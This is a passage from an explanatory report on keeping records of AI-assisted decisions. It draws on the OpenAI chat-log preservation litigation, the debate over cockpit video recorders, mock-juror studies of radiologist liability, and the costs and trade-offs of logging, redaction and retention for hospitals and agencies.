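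According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order affected users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and many business customers who connected their own software to its models. It did not affect businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or the answers. A hospital whose triage supplier works on those terms has to keep its own copy of each recommendation, because a court order cannot recover one from the supplier.

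ChatGPT users had little say over the chats OpenAI was holding. *OpenAI will stop saving most ChatGPT users' deleted chats* reports that a few users tried to intervene, but the court refused because they were not parties to the lawsuit. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) points out that staff who used personal accounts for work questions may also have put their employers' information into the preserved logs.

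The publishers and OpenAI eventually agreed to end the arrangement. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), dated 9 October, ended the general duty to preserve logs as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to certain listed web domains. OpenAI says only a small, audited legal and security team can open the data it still holds.

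The dispute then turned to who could read the logs. In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to give the publishers 20 million chats. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* lists the privacy safeguards he relied on: the sample's limited size, the removal of identifying details and an existing order restricting use of the material. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

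In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it had made billions of conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them.

The May 2025 order applied only to future deletions, so it could not bring back chats OpenAI had already erased. It also affected a very large number of people not involved in the lawsuit. In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for a particular user, region or product. A hospital with such a system could keep one patient's screenshots when she complains, without keeping everyone else's.

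### Cameras in the cockpit

Jim Hall, who chaired the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), asked for cockpit image recorders before the investigators of Air France flight 447 did. In 2000 he urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require them on airliners by 1 January 2005. According to The Air Current, he cited five investigations that images would have helped. One was into the 1999 crash of EgyptAir flight 990, where the recorders captured changes in the controls but no images of what the pilots did to cause them.

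Investigators faced a similar gap after an Air India crash killed 260 people in 2025. NDTV's *flydubai Scare Renews Debate Over Cockpit Video Recorders* reports that the fuel switches had moved to "cutoff", and that one pilot asked the other why he had moved them. The other said he had not. In a hospital, a "user approved" entry leaves the same doubt about who acted if several people share a login.

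Air Freight News reports that after a cargo jet crashed near Houston in 2019, the NTSB could not conclusively determine what the displays were showing the crew. This kind of evidence matters most for tracing what influenced a decision. The NTSB said a well-placed camera could have supplied it.

Pilots' unions object that cockpit voice recordings invade pilots' privacy and that others could misuse them. Flying's *FAA Proposes Extending Cockpit Voice Recording to 25 Hours* describes the concerns of the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest US pilots' union. The law requires the NTSB to keep the recordings private, but does not stop airlines or others from disclosing them. Some pilots also fear losing their licences over what a recording reveals.

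A 2023 helicopter crash in Australia helps explain why both sides feel strongly. To Vima's *Η τραγωδία της Air India που μπορεί να αλλάξει τα δεδομένα* (2025) reports that investigators called video from a factory-fitted camera invaluable in finding out why the aircraft broke up in flight. The video also showed the pilot, who died, using a phone, eating and drinking.

Confidentiality can also fail in unexpected ways. The NTSB is not allowed to publish cockpit audio, but after a cargo plane crashed in Louisville in November 2025, it released a spectrogram, an image of the sound's frequencies over time. According to NDTV, someone used AI to reconstruct the audio from the image, and the NTSB temporarily closed public access to its investigation files.

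In August 2025 a panel of experts from the FAA and the aviation industry advised against requiring cockpit video. The debate resumed in September 2026 after a pilot on a flydubai flight stabbed his colleague and the aircraft plunged more than 14,000 feet. The FAA was still reviewing the panel's advice at the end of that month, so US airliners don't have to carry image recorders. Regulators have been more willing to extend audio recording. Bloomberg Government's *Cockpit Voice Recorders Must Retain 25 Hours of Data* (2026) reports a new FAA rule that raises the recording time on new airliners from two hours to 25.

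### Which protections would suit a hospital

Aviation already limits how investigators and regulators may use recordings, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) extends some of these limits to images. Some of the limits would be easier than others to apply in a hospital or a benefits agency.

ICAO's specifications allow designers to leave the heads and shoulders of seated pilots out of cockpit images. A hospital could do the same, since recording the triage screen rarely requires filming the clinician's face. Under FAA rules, the agency does not use voice recordings to fine pilots or take action against their licences. A hospital could similarly bar managers from using display logs for discipline or performance scores, with a stated exception for suspected deliberate harm. The rule would have to bind the employer, because the pilots' union complains that the FAA's rules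 do not. It would also need technical enforcement, because managers could look at the logs every day, whereas people usually examine cockpit recordings only after an accident.

Aviation's restrictions on who may see a recording at all are harder to apply to records of AI recommendations. ICAO tells states not to release cockpit recordings for purposes other than accident investigation, unless a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. Passengers' families can usually prove that a crash killed someone without the cockpit recording, but a patient challenging an AI-assisted discharge may have no evidence besides the record of how the decision was made.

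Existing health law usefully distinguishes material produced for safety reviews from the patient's medical record. In England, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body generally may not disclose what staff tell it in an investigation, though the High Court can order disclosure. In the United States, a 2005 law protects the analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations. Neither protection removes the patient's access to her medical record.

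A deployer could give the decision subject the recommendation, a record of the screen, the decision and the reasons, and reserve cursor movements and viewing times for an independent investigator or a court. A complete ban on disclosing cursor movements and viewing times would go too far, because in the Cigna case the average time of 1.2 seconds per claim exposed the lack of individual review.

### How staff respond to being recorded

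Records can make people more careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, had students perform simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than those who did not. Making them accountable for other things, such as response time, did not reduce these errors. A hospital that uses its logs mainly to find slow clinicians may therefore encourage automation errors.

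Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems at work. Fifty-eight agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 called the change positive. One respondent said colleagues had become "more careful" when entering orders and customer details.

In the same survey, 22 respondents said that employees had changed their behaviour, sometimes for the better, and 23 said that employees had tried to push back against record-keeping or evade it. In 47 cases, the organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. One respondent described an "Orwellian feeling". Only 18 respondents were concerned that their organisation might reuse the data for other purposes.

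Chappidi and colleagues also note that staff could appear to comply while making the records less truthful, by adjusting the timing of entries, putting events in a favourable category, or falsifying records. The survey gives no figures for how common any of these is. The nearest evidence is one respondent's account of colleagues who changed large amounts of information to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. The bitemporal records described earlier would reveal both changes.

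The figures don't represent workplaces in general, because Chappidi and colleagues recruited people with software experience through an online panel, and most had no more than five years in their role. Respondents reported what they had noticed about colleagues, who might have hidden evasion from them. The questions covered record-keeping about many kinds of algorithmic systems, so the survey doesn't show how clinicians would react to a log of their responses to AI advice.

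### Mock jurors and the cost of disagreeing

Clinicians may also worry about how a jury would interpret the record. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about AI.

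| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Participants were much more likely to side with the patient when the AI's finding contradicted the radiologist's. An AI that made the same mistake gave the radiologist little protection unless participants also learned the AI's error rate. Each of the five groups had only about 260 people, so the difference between 56% and 50% could be due to chance.

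A record that shows only "AI: bleed detected" and "radiologist: no bleed" could make the radiologist look reckless. If the record also shows how often the tool raises false alarms, a jury can see why a careful radiologist might disagree. This is a practical reason to store every recommendation with the uncertainty that the evidence supports.

A later experiment by the same group suggests that blame also depends on how many times the radiologist read the scan. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who dismissed an AI warning after reading the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. A locked baseline judgement would be good evidence of a separate first reading. AJMC (2026) notes that the effect of a second reading is unknown when the AI misses the abnormality.

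In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) studied how 2,000 US adults judged doctors who received AI advice. When the AI system recommended standard care and the patient came to harm, participants judged a doctor who had accepted the advice less harshly than one who had rejected it. But when the system recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce how harshly participants judged the doctor.

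All of these participants were lay people reading short scenarios, without lawyers, expert witnesses or other jurors to persuade them. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) points out that in some countries court-appointed experts determine liability instead. Doctors may still change their behaviour because of what they believe a court would do.

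This evidence suggests that record-keeping could affect clinicians in two ways. A clinician who knows that someone may examine her approval may read the notes before clicking, or she may agree with the tool because a record of disagreement could be used against her. Both effects can occur, and which is stronger probably depends on what the hospital records and whom it criticises.

In the earlier example using McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a penalty for overriding the tool doubled the cost of an unnecessary stay from 1 to 2, which raised the clinician's threshold for discharge from 5% to about 9.5%. A record of overrides could act as that penalty. If the hospital reviews approvals just as critically, and this doubles the cost of a wrong discharge from 19 to 38, the threshold returns to 5%. A rule like the Home Office's, which requires reasons only for rejections, adds a penalty for overriding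 the tool but none for wrongly approving its recommendation.

### Storage is cheap and staff time is not

The table is based on a hypothetical large agency that makes 10 million AI-assisted decisions a year, with storage at $0.02 per gigabyte per month and staff costs of $40 an hour.

| Record for each decision | Total in a year | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kB of structured data | 50 GB | $12 |
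| A 300 kB screenshot | 3 TB | $720 |
| Two minutes of video at 15 MB | 150 TB | $36,000 |
| 20 seconds of typed reasons | About 55,600 staff hours | $2.2 million |

The storage costs are for holding one year's records for a year. Storing three copies of ten years of screenshots would still cost the agency only about $21,600 a year. The typed reasons would take the time of about 35 full-time staff at 1,600 hours each.

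Structured data could be much larger than 5 kB, which holds only about 800 words. Chappidi and colleagues cite research in which mobile apps generated gigabytes of audit data within minutes. But even if each decision produced 5 MB, a thousand times as much, the total would be 50 TB and would cost $12,000 to store.

Besides the cost of wages, recording reasons can take staff time away from other work. For a clinician who sees 40 patients in a shift, 20 seconds per patient adds up to more than 13 minutes, which she might otherwise have spent examining someone. If the reasons turn into stock phrases, the agency will get little evidence from them.

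Protecting privacy takes staff time too. If removing other patients' names took 30 seconds per screenshot, it would add up to about 83,300 hours a year, 50% more than typing the reasons. Capturing only the relevant window would avoid most of this work.

### What each remedy loses

Every way to reduce these costs and intrusions removes some evidence.

| Remedy | How it helps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
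| Tiers by consequence | Keeps detailed records only for serious decisions | Evidence about decisions that nobody expected to be serious |
| References instead of copies | Leaves patient data in one place | The evidence itself, if the original changes or disappears |
| Redaction | Hides people and details that seem irrelevant | Details that turn out to matter, and sometimes the ability to search |
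| Short retention with a legal hold | Deletes most records quickly | Evidence in cases where the complaint comes after deletion |
| Split access | Keeps records from managers and casual users | Speed, and some everyday learning from the records |
| Sampling | Reduces staff time and the number of people affected | A record of most individual decisions |

Tiered recording can save the most staff time. In the agency example, the agency could keep the structured log for every decision, add a screenshot for the 10% that are hardest to reverse, and also require typed reasons for the most serious 1%, such as those involving detention or possible death. It could also make a full record for a random 1% of the others. The agency would store about 330 GB of screenshots, and staff would spend about 1,100 hours typing instead of 55,600.

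The tier should depend on what could happen if the decision is wrong, not on the AI system's estimate of the risk. The triage tool rated the woman "low risk", so a hospital that based its tiers on that estimate would have kept its least detailed record of the case it most needed to investigate. Any decision to discharge a patient with chest pain belongs in the top tier, whatever the score.

References work well if the original system keeps every version, because the decision record can identify the troponin entry as it stood at 02:14 without copying it. A hash of the entry lets a reviewer detect a later change but can't restore the old value. References could fail in a system like the Home Office's case tool, which apparently keeps recommendations for longer than most of the data behind them.

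Redaction can destroy evidence of unfairness. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British case in which police deleted the images of people whom a face recognition system had not matched. The deletion protected those people's privacy but made it harder to check whether the system treated different groups fairly. In the OpenAI case, Particle's *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* reports the publishers' claim that billions of redactions had obscured the names of news outlets and journalists, which the publishers needed for their searches. It is safer to keep the original under restricted access for as long as the law allows and redact the copies that reviewers receive.

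A supplier can go further and keep only a signal derived from the data. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic requires business customers who use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention. OpenAI is testing a system that would send it a narrowly defined safety signal without keeping the conversation. A hospital could use such a signal to detect that its clinicians were accepting advice unusually fast, but an investigator could not later use it to answer questions it was not designed for.

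Split access loses the least evidence, provided the people who control access are independent. A hospital could require both a patient safety officer and a staff representative to approve any request to open cursor logs, with a court able to overrule them. If only the hospital's lawyers controlled access, a patient in a dispute with the hospital would have to trust the opposing side to say what the logs contained.

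Short retention works only if someone notices a problem in time. If the hospital deletes records after 30 days, a patient who complains on day 45 is too late. Software could automatically suspend deletion when a patient dies or returns to hospital, or when a contradicting result arrives. But if the hospital keeps full records only for patients who came to harm, an investigator will have no comparison cases, so it should also keep those of a random sample of ordinary cases for the same length of time.
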